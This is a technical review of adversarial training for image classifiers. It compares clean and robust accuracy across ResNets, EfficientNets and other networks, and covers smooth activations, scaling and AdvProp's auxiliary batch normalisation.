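The extra images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training from 7.9 points to 4.6, compared with standard models trained on the same images. For TRADES, the loss fell from 11.2 points to 6.7. Limited data therefore explains a good part of the loss on CIFAR-10. It could also explain the rest, particularly because the standard model's labels for the extra images are sometimes wrong.

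Whether robustness lowers clean accuracy also depends on the type of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained a network to withstand rotations and small shifts of the image, robust accuracy rose from 0.2% to 73.9% and clean accuracy from 94.6% to 95.0%.

### Does the cost come from the training methods?

In theory, adversarial training can fail where another method succeeds with the same data. Hanneke and Shaeiri describe an earlier result showing that, for a certain simple family of classifiers, no method that must choose a single member of the family can learn robustly, however much data it has. Idealised adversarial training is such a method. Their own procedure trains many robust classifiers, each on a random subset of about half the examples, and combines their votes. The exact version is impractical because it would need a classifier for every possible subset. The guarantee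 again concerns robust error, not clean accuracy.

Experiments by Yang and colleagues suggest that the networks are large enough to be both accurate and robust. On CIFAR-10, a network trained only on attacked images correctly classified 99.8% of clean training images and 93.5% of attacked ones. On test images, those figures fell to 83.5% and 43.5%. More data or a better training method might narrow this gap.

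To test the training method alone, they added dropout without any extra data. On SVHN, dropout raised clean accuracy under TRADES with β = 3 from 91.9% to 94.1%, and robust accuracy from 54.4% to 62.4%. Part of the drop in clean accuracy on SVHN therefore came from the original training method. A standard network with dropout still had 96.7% clean accuracy, 2.6 points more than the TRADES network with dropout.

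Dropout helped less, and less consistently, on CIFAR-10. TRADES with β = 6 gained 0.2 points of clean accuracy and 3.7 of robust accuracy, while adversarial training gained 1.7 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.4 of robust accuracy. EfficientNets already train with dropout, so adding it can't provide the same gain for them.

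## What does adversarial training cost, and do larger models pay less?

Training a network on attacked images makes it much harder to fool with PGD. On ImageNet, this has lowered clean accuracy by about 2 to 18 points and required extra computation. Larger networks usually end up more robust, but whether they also lose less clean accuracy depends on the training method. EfficientNet-L1, which is larger than B7, lost 1.9 points in one study, and EfficientNetV2-L lost 17.9 in another.

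### The objective and the training loop

In the version of adversarial training that Mądry and colleagues proposed, each image counts not with its own loss but with the highest loss that an attacker could cause within the budget:

min over θ of E[ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ], with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every i

Here θ stands for the weights, E for the average over the training images and δ for the perturbation. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so PGD approximates it. One round of training goes like this:

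1. Take a batch of training images and add a little random noise.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run K steps of PGD on the batch.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked images, with their correct labels, and adjust the weights to lower it.
4. Discard the attacked images. The weights have changed, so the next round needs new attacks.

All the adversarially trained ImageNet models in this section trained only on attacked images, whereas TRADES also includes clean images in its loss.

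Standard training needs one forward and backward pass through the network per update. Each PGD step adds another, so adversarial training with K steps needs K + 1 passes, and ten-step PGD can take about 11 times as much compute. *Smooth Adversarial Training* (Xie, Tan and colleagues, 2020) used a single step from a random starting point, which took only about 1.5 times as long as standard training.

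Another shortcut, "free" adversarial training, uses each batch several times in a row. Each backward pass supplies the gradients for both the pixels and the weights, so the attack and the network improve together with almost no extra computation per update. Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, trained 36 networks this way, using each batch four times.

The adversarial training methods that use the least compute produce worse models. *RobArch* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) compared full adversarial training with Fast-AT, which uses one-step attacks, only 15 epochs and lower-precision arithmetic. Fast-AT can train a ResNet-50 in under 13 hours. It gave 56.1% clean accuracy and 30.4% robust accuracy under ten-step PGD at 4/255, compared with 63.9% and 39.7% for the full method.

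One-step training can also fail completely through catastrophic overfitting, in which a network learns to resist only the single-step attack it trains against. When Peng and colleagues shrank the filters in ResNet-50's first layer from 7×7 to 5×5 and trained the network with Fast-AT, it had 59.6% clean accuracy and 0.09% robust accuracy.

The training budget also affects the price. These are their results for ResNet-50 with Fast-AT:

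| Training budget | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 4/255 | PGD at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5/255 | 60.0% | 43.1% | 25.3% | 6.5% |
| 5/255 | 56.1% | 42.7% | 30.4% | 12.6% |
| 7.5/255 | 49.8% | 36.9% | 27.0% | 13.9% |

Training against 7.5/255 lowered clean accuracy by another 6.3 points and improved robustness only against the strongest attack. Against a 4/255 attack, the network did worse than the one trained against 5/255.

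### Why ReLU weakens adversarial training

ReLU's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses zero. Standard training uses slopes only to update the weights, but adversarial training also uses them to build the attacks, so this jump can harm both the updates and the attacks. Xie and colleagues tested this on ResNet-50, training with one-step attacks and measuring robust accuracy with 200 steps of PGD, both with a perturbation limit of 4/255.

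They left ReLU in place when the network computed its outputs. When it computed gradients, they replaced ReLU's slope with that of a smooth curve called parametric softplus:

f(x) = (1/α) · log(1 + exp(αx)), with slope 1 / (1 + exp(−αx))

With α = 10, the slope is 0.27 at x = −0.1 and 0.73 at x = 0.1, compared with 0 and 1 for ReLU.

| Where the smooth slope replaced ReLU's | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
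|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 68.8% | 33.0% |
| In the attack | 68.3% | 34.5% |
| In the weight updates | 69.4% | 35.8% |
| In both | 68.9% | 36.9% |

Smooth gradients strengthen the attack. They cut a normally trained ResNet-50's accuracy under a one-step attack from 16.9% to 12.9%. Training on the harder images that this stronger attack produces made the network more robust but slightly less accurate on clean images. Using smooth gradients in the weight updates improved both robustness and clean accuracy, and lowered the training loss.

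Extra computation, by contrast, raised one kind of accuracy and lowered the other. Using two attack steps instead of one raised robust accuracy by 0.6 points and lowered clean accuracy by 0.1. Doubling the number of epochs raised clean accuracy by 2.6 points but lowered robust accuracy by 1.8.

The full method, smooth adversarial training, uses a smooth activation for the outputs as well as the gradients. Parametric softplus raised robust accuracy to 38.7%. SiLU, the activation EfficientNets use, did best, with 42.3% robust accuracy and 69.7% clean accuracy.

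Unlike ReLU, SiLU also gives nonzero outputs for negative inputs, which could have explained the gain. To check, the researchers designed an activation that is zero for negative inputs, like ReLU, but rises smoothly from zero. It reached 40.3%, so most of the improvement seems to come from smoothness.

They also tried the reverse, making a smooth activation less smooth. The slope of ELU jumps at zero unless one of its settings equals 1. Raising that setting from 1 to 2 lowered robust accuracy from 41.1% to 33.2%. The same change lowered accuracy by only half a percentage point in a variant of ELU that stays smooth at every setting.

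The SiLU network's accuracy was 48.7% under 5 attack steps, 43.7% under 10, 42.7% under 50 and 42.3% under 200, so the attack had nearly converged. Accuracy fell by more than 25 points when the perturbation budget was raised to 8/255, and to zero at 16/255.

On CIFAR-10, softplus improved a ResNet-18's robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 by 2.3 points over ReLU, but SiLU and ELU made it much worse. SiLU also raised the training error by 4.1 points, so the network was underfitting rather than overfitting.

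The way weight decay is applied may be responsible. In *Revisiting Residual Networks for Adversarial Robustness*, Huang, Lu and colleagues found that smooth activations help on CIFAR-10 only if weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, is not applied to the learned scale and shift in batch normalisation. A follow-up to *RobArch* by Peng and others treats that exclusion as the correct way to apply weight decay, and finds that smooth activations do help.

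### How "free" is the gain?

In adversarial training, replacing ReLU with SiLU raised ResNet-50's robust accuracy by 9.3 points and its clean accuracy by 0.9 points. Xie and colleagues call this improvement free because, compared with adversarial training that uses ReLU, it needs no extra computation and doesn't lower clean accuracy.

An ordinary ResNet-50 with standard training scored 76.8% on clean images, still 7.1 points more than the SiLU network. Adversarial training had lowered clean accuracy by 8.0 points, and the change of activation recovered 0.9 of them.

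EfficientNets already use SiLU, so they gain nothing from the switch. Adversarial training should therefore work better on them than on an otherwise similar network with ReLU.

### Scaling up with smooth adversarial training

Xie and colleagues next enlarged ResNet-50 in each of the dimensions that EfficientNets scale. All the networks below use SiLU.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
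|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 224-pixel input | 69.7% | 42.3% |
| 2 times deeper | 72.9% | 45.5% |
| 3 times deeper | 73.9% | 46.0% |
| 2 times wider | 71.2% | 42.5% |
| 4 times wider | 73.6% | 45.1% |
| 299-pixel input | 70.9% | 43.8% |
| 380-pixel input | 71.6% | 44.1% |
| 3 times deeper, 4 times wider, 380-pixel input | 78.2% | 51.2% |

Larger inputs improved robustness here but reduced it in Tang and colleagues' experiments with standard training. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that PGD training, if strong enough, makes high resolution less harmful to robustness. Xie and colleagues suggest that a larger image lets the training attack find harder examples and gives the network more detail to learn from.

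The paper concludes that scaling all three dimensions together works best. Its table doesn't quite establish this, because the combined network also uses far more computation than any of the others. The combined network gains 8.9 points of robust accuracy, close to the 8.3-point sum of the separate gains from depth, width and resolution.

With ReLU, tripling the depth raised robust accuracy from 33.0% to 39.4%, which is still lower than the plain ResNet-50's robust accuracy with SiLU. The network enlarged in all three dimensions reached 46.3% with ReLU, about five points below its SiLU version.

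The EfficientNet experiments used the standard model sizes instead of varying each dimension separately. With the same training recipe as the ResNets, clean accuracy rose from 65.1% for B0 to 79.8% for B7, and robust accuracy rose from 37.6% to 57.0%. L1 reached 80.5% clean accuracy and 58.0% robust accuracy.

L1 improved further, to 82.2% clean and 58.6% robust accuracy, with a recipe closer to the one Tan and Le had used. The changes included dropout, AutoAugment, weaker weight decay and twice as many epochs. The researchers also stopped training early to prevent catastrophic overfitting, and averaged the weights over training. The best earlier ImageNet model they cite had 72.7% clean and 47.0% robust accuracy.

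L1 scored 84.1% when trained with the same improved recipe but no attacks, so adversarial training lowered its clean accuracy by 1.9 points. B0 scored 12.0 points below the clean accuracy Tan and Le published for it, and B7 scored 4.5 points below. These two gaps are probably larger than the loss from adversarial training alone, because Tan and Le's recipe was better suited to EfficientNets.

L1's 84.1% is slightly below the 84.3% that Tan and Le reported for the smaller B7, so extra size had stopped helping standard training on clean images. This may explain part of the narrowing, because adversarial training still had room to improve. The gap would have shrunk even if adversarial training still lowered accuracy just as much relative to a standard model that could use the added capacity.

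### Which parts of an EfficientNet help?

B0 and ResNet-50 have nearly the same clean accuracy after standard training, 77.1% and 76.8%. After smooth adversarial training, B0 trails by 4.6 points on clean images and 4.7 under PGD. B0 has a fifth as many parameters, which may matter more when the training images are harder. Some of its components may also be poorly suited to adversarial training.

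Peng and colleagues trained more than 150 networks on ImageNet to find out which components help. They started from ResNet-50 and changed one thing at a time, generally keeping the parameter count near 26 million. The figures below are for Fast-AT and ten-step PGD at 4/255.

| Change to ResNet-50 | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.1% | 30.4% |
| SiLU instead of ReLU | 58.2% | 34.1% |
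| Squeeze-and-excitation added | 57.8% | 32.6% |
| More layers, fewer in the last stage | 57.4% | 33.3% |
| 5×5 filters, with 79% more parameters | 56.7% | 32.8% |

SiLU is the clearest advantage for EfficientNets. Squeeze-and-excitation also helped on ImageNet. It adds 2.2 million parameters, but even when Peng and colleagues narrowed a later version of their network to offset them, it raised robust accuracy by 1.8 points.

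On CIFAR-10, by contrast, Huang and colleagues found that the standard form of squeeze-and-excitation lowered a large network's clean accuracy by 0.9 points and its robust accuracy by 0.6. They suspect that it amplifies or suppresses some channels too strongly. Adding a path that carries the original channel values around the squeeze-and-excitation block turned the loss into a gain of 0.9 points.

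The disagreement may depend on the size of the small network that computes the channel weights. Its reduction ratio is the number of channels divided by the number of units in its middle layer. On CIFAR-10, Peng and others found that ratios from 2 to 16 improved robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 0.5 to 0.8 points, while ratios of 32 and 64 reduced it by 0.2 and 0.9 points. These results don't fully resolve the disagreement, because Huang and colleagues found that robustness fell at a ratio of 16 in a network about ten times larger.

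MBConv's shape is probably a disadvantage for robustness. It is an inverted bottleneck, which expands the channels before filtering them, whereas ResNet-50 reduces them first. Peng and colleagues found that inverted bottlenecks lower robustness, especially in the later stages. In the CIFAR-10 experiments of Huang and colleagues, the inverted bottleneck never beat both of the other block designs at any network size.

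Depthwise filtering may be a second handicap. Peng and colleagues split the channels into groups that the network filters separately. Accuracy was higher with two groups than with one, but declined gradually as they added more. A depthwise convolution is the extreme case, with one group per channel.

Both studies favour deep, narrow networks over shallow, wide ones. Compound scaling also makes networks deeper relative to their width, since each step adds 20% to the depth and 10% to the width.

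EfficientNetV2, which uses ordinary convolutions in its early stages, did slightly better than the original 2019 EfficientNet. With Fast-AT, its small version reached 57.6% clean and 33.5% robust accuracy with 21 million parameters, compared with 55.9% and 33.3% for EfficientNet-B5 with 30 million. Both models were more accurate than ResNet-50 under PGD, but RegNetY-3.2GF, a convolutional network with 19 million parameters, did better than either, with 59.2% clean and 34.8% robust accuracy.

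### A small comparison on CIFAR-10

In *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022), Huang, Tao and colleagues trained an EfficientNet of unstated size and three other networks against seven-step PGD. They then tested the networks with 20-step PGD at 8/255 and with CW, an attack that targets the gap between the correct label's score and the highest score for a wrong label.

| Network | Clean accuracy | Under PGD | Under CW |
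|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 76.7% | 43.1% | 39.8% |
| MobileNetV2 | 83.0% | 44.4% | 30.2% |
| EfficientNet | 76.1% | 45.4% | 46.4% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 85.9% | 44.5% | 26.6% |

The EfficientNet was the most robust network but the least accurate on clean images. Under PGD, it scored only one point higher than networks that beat it by 7 to 10 points on clean images, so its balance is worse if PGD is the only threat, but its lead under CW was very large.

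The paper attributes the better results under PGD to greater capacity than ResNet-20's. Capacity can't explain the ranking, because WideResNet-34-10, a very large network, did no better than MobileNetV2, which is designed for phones. The paper gives one result per network and doesn't state the EfficientNet's size, so the comparison can't separate the effect of its architecture from ordinary variation between training runs.

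### Smaller gains in a larger comparison

Awad and colleagues tested many more families, using one procedure for all the convolutional networks and a separate one for transformers. They trained at 2/255 on 224×224 images and tested with 20 steps of PGD.

| Model | Parameters (millions) | Clean | PGD at 2/255 | PGD at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 5.3 | 64.7% | 34.8% | 13.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 19.5 | 68.1% | 39.2% | 16.7% |
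| EfficientNet-B7 | 66.7 | 68.6% | 40.8% | 18.5% |
| EfficientNetV2-S | 21.6 | 68.1% | 39.8% | 17.9% |
| EfficientNetV2-L | 119.0 | 66.5% | 37.7% | 17.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 25.6 | 60.6% | 31.5% | 13.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 60.4 | 62.2% | 33.0% | 14.1% |
| ViT-Tiny/16 | 5.7 | 59.9% | 26.0% | 7.5% |
| ViT-Large/16 | 304.3 | 72.4% | 36.6% | 12.6% |

Larger models were usually more robust, but the gains were modest. From B0 to B7, clean accuracy rose by 3.9 points and robust accuracy at 4/255 by 4.9. Xie and colleagues found increases of 14.7 and 19.4 points. EfficientNetV2-L did worse than the much smaller EfficientNetV2-S on all three measures.

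The two studies report similar clean accuracy for B0, at 65.1% and 64.7%, but not for B7. One reason may be that Awad and colleagues gave every model 224-pixel images, so resolution, one of the three dimensions of compound scaling, did not increase with model size. This probably explains only part of the difference, since raising ResNet-50's input from 224 to 380 pixels added less than two points in Xie and colleagues' tests. Awad and colleagues also used the loss on clean images to decide when to stop training, and they may have stopped before the largest models could become robust.

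Robust accuracy at 4/255 is low throughout because the models were trained against attacks half that size. The mismatch affected the transformers most. ViT-Large/16 has the highest clean accuracy in the study, but at 4/255 it is less accurate than B0.

Large models did not lose less clean accuracy either. On a sample of 2,000 images, adversarial training lowered clean accuracy by 11.8 points for ResNet-152, 17.9 for EfficientNetV2-L and 18.5 for NASNetLarge, another network designed by automated search. B7's loss of 8.2 points looks small because its standard version scored only 76.2% on these images, far below its usual 84.3%.

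### Size, design and data

The *RobArch* networks provide a cleaner test of size, because Peng and colleagues gave them all the same design and full adversarial training. These figures are for AutoAttack at 4/255:

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 26 | 63.9% | 35.0% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 69 | 68.4% | 38.1% |
| RobArch-S | 26 | 70.2% | 44.1% |
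| RobArch-M | 46 | 71.9% | 46.3% |
| RobArch-L | 104 | 73.4% | 48.9% |
| XCiT-S12 (transformer) | 26 | 72.3% | 41.8% |
| XCiT-L12 (transformer) | 104 | 73.8% | 47.6% |

Redesigning ResNet-50 without enlarging it added 9.2 points of robust accuracy. The redesign included SiLU, squeeze-and-excitation, more depth and a wider first layer. Making the redesigned network four times larger added another 4.8 points.

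Network design also affected robustness on CIFAR-10. Huang and colleagues trained more than 1,200 networks and combined the best components into a family called RobustResNets. One of these, with 147 million parameters, reached 61.1% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 without extra data. The previous best result they cite, 60.1%, came from a WideResNet with 267 million parameters.

On CIFAR-10, more training data helped more than a larger model. The table gives results from Peng and others for two WideResNets under AutoAttack at 8/255. The generated images came from a diffusion model, which learns to produce new pictures like those in its training set.

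| Training data | 37 million parameters: clean | Robust | 267 million parameters: clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 only | 85.4% | 48.5% | 86.3% | 50.2% |
| With 1 million generated images | 90.6% | 61.7% | 91.8% | 65.0% |
| With 50 million generated images | – | – | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Without extra images, a network seven times larger had robust accuracy only 1.7 points higher than the smaller one. Adding a million generated images raised the smaller network's robust accuracy by 13.2 points and widened the larger network's lead to 3.4 points. Training methods also differed between these results, so the extra images may not explain all of the improvement. The pattern still fits the theory of Schmidt and colleagues that robust learning needs more examples.

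Extra data also reduced the drop in clean accuracy. The 93.3% in the last row is about two points below the 95.2% that Raghunathan and colleagues measured for a standard WideResNet.

These gains may eventually stop. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) describes a study by Bartoldson and others in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 grew with model and dataset size but levelled off near 90%. One reason is that some attacked images no longer look like their original class, even to people.

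Zimmerli and colleagues' own results give data a much smaller role. They tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against colour changes, geometric masks, common corruptions and other alterations that don't use gradients. They fitted the share of initially correct images that each model then got wrong:

failure rate = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(training images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

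A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the failure rate by 12.5 percentage points, and a tenfold increase in training images lowers it by only 0.46 points. If the formula leaves out model size, the same increase in images appears to lower the failure rate by 3.2 points, because larger models tend to be trained on larger datasets.

The formula doesn't contradict the CIFAR-10 results, because it doesn't measure how much extra images help adversarial training. None of the 36 models had trained on PGD attacks, and none of the tests used PGD. Data quality also varied. DINOv2, which trained on 142 million carefully selected images, had a lower failure rate than models trained on about 155 times as many.

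### The best results on ImageNet

EfficientNet-L1 has the highest accuracy of the models in these studies, with 82.2% on clean images and 58.6% under 200-step PGD at 4/255. RobArch-L scored 48.9% under AutoAttack, which is harder to withstand than PGD. That was the highest score in RobustBench's ImageNet ranking when Peng and colleagues published it in 2023, so the current record is at least 48.9%.

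The difference in attacks explains only part of the gap between the two models. RobArch-L has 51.0% robust accuracy under 100-step PGD, 2.1 points more than under AutoAttack. For the two smaller RobArch networks, the difference is 3.0 and 3.6 points. If L1's robust accuracy fell by a similar amount under AutoAttack, it would be about 55% or 56%.

### Robust models as a source of attacks

Adversarially training one model can make other people's models easier to attack. An attacker who can't inspect a target may build the attack on a different network, called a surrogate, and hope it transfers. Awad and colleagues built such attacks on four small networks and tried them on eight larger ones, at 16/255. The table gives the targets' accuracy, so a lower figure means a more successful attack.

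| Surrogate's training | Target's training | Average accuracy | B0 attacking B7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Standard | 32.9% | 14.4% |
| Standard | Adversarial | 48.1% | 43.1% |
| Adversarial | Standard | 26.6% | 22.9% |
| Adversarial | Adversarial | 13.2% | 6.4% |

An adversarially trained B7 withstands attacks built on a standard B0 fairly well, but attacks built on an adversarially trained B0 defeat it almost completely. Awad and colleagues think that robust networks all learn similar features, such as an animal's head and legs, so an attack on those features works on all of them. Publishing one robust model could therefore make others easier to attack.

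The budget of 16/255 is eight times the one these models trained against, and the effect may be weaker at 4/255. Robust surrogates aren't always better, since attacks generated on the standard B0 were more effective against a standard B7.

### When is a robust model better overall?

If a share q of the images that a model receives are attacked and the rest are clean, its overall accuracy is

(1 − q) · C + q · R

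where C is its clean accuracy and R its robust accuracy. Setting this equal for a standard model (s) and an adversarially trained one (a) gives the break-even share:

q = (Cₛ − Cₐ) / [ (Cₛ − Cₐ) + (Rₐ − Rₛ) ]

For ResNet-50 with SiLU, adversarial training lowers clean accuracy by 7.1 points and gives 42.3% robust accuracy. If the standard model gets every attacked image wrong, the two models have equal overall accuracy when 7.1 / (7.1 + 42.3) = 14.4% of images are attacked.

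Xie and colleagues don't report the standard model's accuracy under 200-step PGD, but their improved one-step attack already reduced the model's accuracy to 12.9%. If accuracy under 200-step PGD were also 12.9%, the break-even share would be 7.1 / (7.1 + 29.4) = 19.5%. The true share should lie between the two estimates.

At q = 10%, the standard ResNet-50 would classify at least 691 of 1,000 images correctly, and the robust one about 670. At q = 20%, the robust model would classify about 642 correctly, and the standard one between 614 and 640.

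The other break-even shares below are also calculated assuming that the standard model fails on every attacked image. The clean accuracies for the standard B0 and B7 models come from Tan and Le.

| Model | Clean, standard | Clean, adversarial | Robust at 4/255 | Break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 with ReLU | 76.8% | 68.8% | 33.0% | 19.5% |
| ResNet-50 with SiLU | 76.8% | 69.7% | 42.3% | 14.4% |
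| EfficientNet-B0 | 77.1% | 65.1% | 37.6% | 24.2% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.3% | 79.8% | 57.0% | 7.3% |
| EfficientNet-L1 | 84.1% | 82.2% | 58.6% | 3.1% |
| EfficientNetV2-L, from Awad and colleagues | 84.4% | 66.5% | 17.0% | 51.3% |

With smooth adversarial training, B0 is worth using only if more than about one image in four is attacked, and for L1 that threshold falls to one in 32. The EfficientNetV2-L that Awad and colleagues trained is worth using only if more than half of its inputs are attacked.

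The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much damage as one on a clean image, the gain from robustness counts ten times as much, and the break-even share for ResNet-50 with SiLU drops from 14.4% to 7.1 / (7.1 + 423) = 1.7%. For a photo-sorting app that nobody has reason to attack, even L1's break-even share of 3.1% may be too high to justify the lost accuracy and extra training.

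## How can AdvProp raise clean accuracy with adversarial examples?

Training only on attacked images lowers clean accuracy. When Xie and colleagues trained EfficientNet-B3 this way, using five-step PGD at 4/255, its clean accuracy fell from 81.7% to 78.2%. Their method, AdvProp, trains on both clean and attacked images but uses separate normalisation layers for the attacked ones. It raised B3's clean accuracy to 81.9% and B7's from 84.5% to 85.2%. AdvProp models also do better on corrupted images, but they probably still fail under PGD at 4/255.

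Xie and colleagues first tried a simpler remedy, training on attacked images for 175 epochs and then on clean ones. B3's clean accuracy recovered to 81.5%, just below standard training, and B7's reached 84.8%, slightly above it. B7 had evidently learned something from the attacked images that helped it classify clean ones. The researchers suspected that the clean phase overwrote part of what it had learned, so they looked for a way to train on both kinds of image at once.

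### Two sets of batch normalisation

The obvious way is to add the two losses:

L(θ, x, y) + max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y)

Earlier work had found that this mixed adversarial training also lowers clean accuracy on ImageNet. Xie and colleagues attribute this to batch normalisation, which computes its mean and standard deviation over the whole training batch. Suppose a channel has a mean of 4 on clean images and 6 on attacked ones, with a standard deviation of 2 on each. A batch that is half clean and half attacked has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.24. After normalisation, the clean images average −0.45 and the attacked ones +0.45, so the next layer has to process two different distributions.

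AdvProp avoids this with an auxiliary batch norm, a second set of normalisation layers used only for attacked images. One training step goes like this:

1. Take a batch of clean images and attack it with PGD, running the network with the auxiliary batch norm.
2. Pass the clean batch through the network with the main batch norm, and compute its loss.
3. Pass the attacked batch through the same network with the auxiliary batch norm, and compute its loss.
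4. Add the losses and adjust the weights to lower the total.

The convolutions and all other layers learn from both batches. The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to B7's parameters, and the researchers discard them after training, so the finished model has the same size and speed as a standard one.

### Gains from B0 to B7

The table gives clean accuracy for each strength of training attack. All the models, including the standard ones, also trained with AutoAugment.

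| Model | Standard | AdvProp, 1/255 | AdvProp, 2/255 | AdvProp, 3/255 | AdvProp, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 77.3% | 77.6% | 77.4% | 77.3% | 77.1% |
| B1 | 79.2% | 79.6% | 79.4% | 79.4% | 79.2% |
| B2 | 80.3% | 80.5% | 80.4% | 80.4% | 80.3% |
| B3 | 81.7% | 81.8% | 81.9% | 81.9% | 81.8% |
| B4 | 83.0% | 83.1% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 83.3% |
| B5 | 83.7% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| B6 | 84.2% | 84.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% | 84.8% |
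| B7 | 84.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% | 85.1% | 85.2% |

Small models have the highest clean accuracy when trained with the weakest attack. Training B0 with the strongest attack gives slightly lower accuracy than standard training. B6 and B7 do best with the strongest attack, and raising the perturbation budget to 6/255 took B7 to 85.3% clean accuracy. Xie and colleagues think that small networks lack the capacity to learn from difficult adversarial images.

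The gains for the smaller models are too small to be sure of. A difference of 0.2 percentage points is 100 test images out of 50,000, and choosing the best of four attack strengths on those same images inflates the measured gain. When Taori and colleagues tested the released models, AdvProp changed clean accuracy by less than 0.2 points in either direction for B0 through B4, but raised it by 0.6 to 0.8 points for B5 through B7.

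AdvProp's benefit is much larger on corrupted images. The mean corruption errors (mCE, lower is better) below are from Xie and colleagues, and the accuracies are Taori and colleagues' averages over all their corruptions.

| Model | mCE, standard | mCE, AdvProp | Corrupted accuracy, standard | Corrupted accuracy, AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 70.7 | 66.2 | 45.3% | 49.9% |
| B1 | 65.1 | 60.2 | 51.2% | 53.7% |
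| B2 | 64.1 | 61.4 | 53.5% | 55.2% |
| B3 | 62.9 | 57.8 | 55.5% | 60.6% |
| B4 | 60.7 | 58.6 | 59.6% | 64.9% |
| B5 | 62.3 | 56.2 | 62.3% | 67.8% |
| B6 | 60.6 | 53.6 | 63.4% | 68.7% |
| B7 | 59.4 | 52.9 | 62.8% | 68.9% |

The introduction to the AdvProp paper reports that B7 gains 0.8 points of clean accuracy and 9.0 points of mCE, but the paper's tables show gains of 0.7 and 6.5.

In Taori and colleagues' tests, AdvProp raised B3's accuracy on corrupted images by 5.1 points but left its clean accuracy at 81.1%, so better clean accuracy can't explain the gain. RandAugment, which doesn't use attacked images, produces about as large a gain for B7. For B5, though, accuracy on corrupted images was only 63.4% with RandAugment, compared with 67.8% with AdvProp.

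### Why do larger networks gain more?

One explanation is that attacked images act as extra training data and so reduce overfitting, which is a bigger problem for larger networks. With neither AutoAugment nor AdvProp, B7 scored 84.0%. AutoAugment raised this by 0.5 points, AdvProp by 0.9 and both together by 1.2. For the smaller B0, AutoAugment added 0.5 points and AdvProp only 0.3.

Xie and colleagues propose another explanation, that larger networks represent clean and attacked images more similarly. They tested this by classifying clean images with trained AdvProp networks, using the auxiliary batch norm instead of the main one. Everything else in the network stayed the same, so any loss of accuracy had to come from the normalisation layers. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points for B0 (from 77.1% to 73.7%), 2.8 points for B4 and 1.9 points for B7.

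The gap in error between the main and auxiliary batch norms is the most direct evidence on model size, but it shrinks in larger models partly because their error rates are lower. Switching to the auxiliary batch norm raises B0's error from 22.9% to 26.3%, a relative increase of 15%, and B7's from 14.8% to 16.7%, a relative increase of 13%. Across all eight sizes, the relative increase is between 13% and 18%, so the gap barely shrinks in proportion to the error rate.

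Mixed training with a single batch norm gives stronger evidence that large EfficientNets can handle both kinds of image. At 4/255, B0 scored 0.9 points lower with this method than with AdvProp, and about 1.1 points lower than with standard training. B7 reached 85.1%, 0.6 points above standard training and 0.1 below AdvProp, so nearly all of its gain in clean accuracy came from training on the attacked images. The auxiliary batch norm mattered more on corrupted images, where B7's mCE was 59.4 with standard training, 56.0 with mixed training and 52.9 with AdvProp.

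Mixed training hurt every ResNet that the researchers tried:

| Network | Standard | Mixed, one batch norm | AdvProp |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.7% | 73.5% | 77.1% |
| ResNet-101 | 78.3% | 76.5% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 79.0% | 77.0% | 79.8% |
| ResNet-200 | 79.3% | 77.9% | 80.1% |

Size alone can't explain the difference, since ResNet-200 has about as many parameters as B7. Xie and colleagues suspect the architecture but leave the question open. One possible cause is the ResNets' use of ReLU, which weakens adversarial training and is absent from EfficientNets. The ResNets also followed an older training recipe, so architecture may not fully explain the difference.

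### Is the mismatch account right?

*Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale* (Xie and Yuille, 2019) gave early support for using separate batch norms for clean and attacked images. Xie and Yuille trained ResNet-152s with perturbations of up to 16/255 and tested them with 2,000 steps of PGD aimed at a random wrong label. Training on both clean and attacked images with one set of batch norms gave 20.9% robust accuracy, while training only on attacked images gave 39.2%. With separate batch norms, a single network reached 38.3% robust accuracy using the set for attacked images and 79.3% clean accuracy using the set for clean images. The stored means and variances of the two sets also differed noticeably.

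But AdvProp also duplicates the learned scale and shift that each batch norm layer applies after normalising, and these turn out to matter more.

Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022), in *Revisiting adapters with adversarial training*, trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet at 4/255 to separate the effect of batch norm's statistics from that of its scales and shifts. When clean and attacked images shared both, robust accuracy dropped to almost zero by the end of training. When they shared the mean and standard deviation but had their own scales and shifts, robust accuracy was just over 34%, matching that of two complete batch norms. The networks also needed separate scales and shifts with two other kinds of normalisation, even though these compute statistics for each image separately, so clean and attacked images can't distort each other's statistics.

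*Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar experiment with a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, using adversarial perturbations of up to 8/255. "Statistics" here means the mean and standard deviation.

| What the two kinds of image share | Layers used in the test | Clean | Ten-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | Shared | 88.1% | 49.8% | 7.0% |
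| Neither statistics nor scales and shifts | Clean | 94.9% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Neither statistics nor scales and shifts | Attacked | 82.8% | 51.3% | 46.2% |
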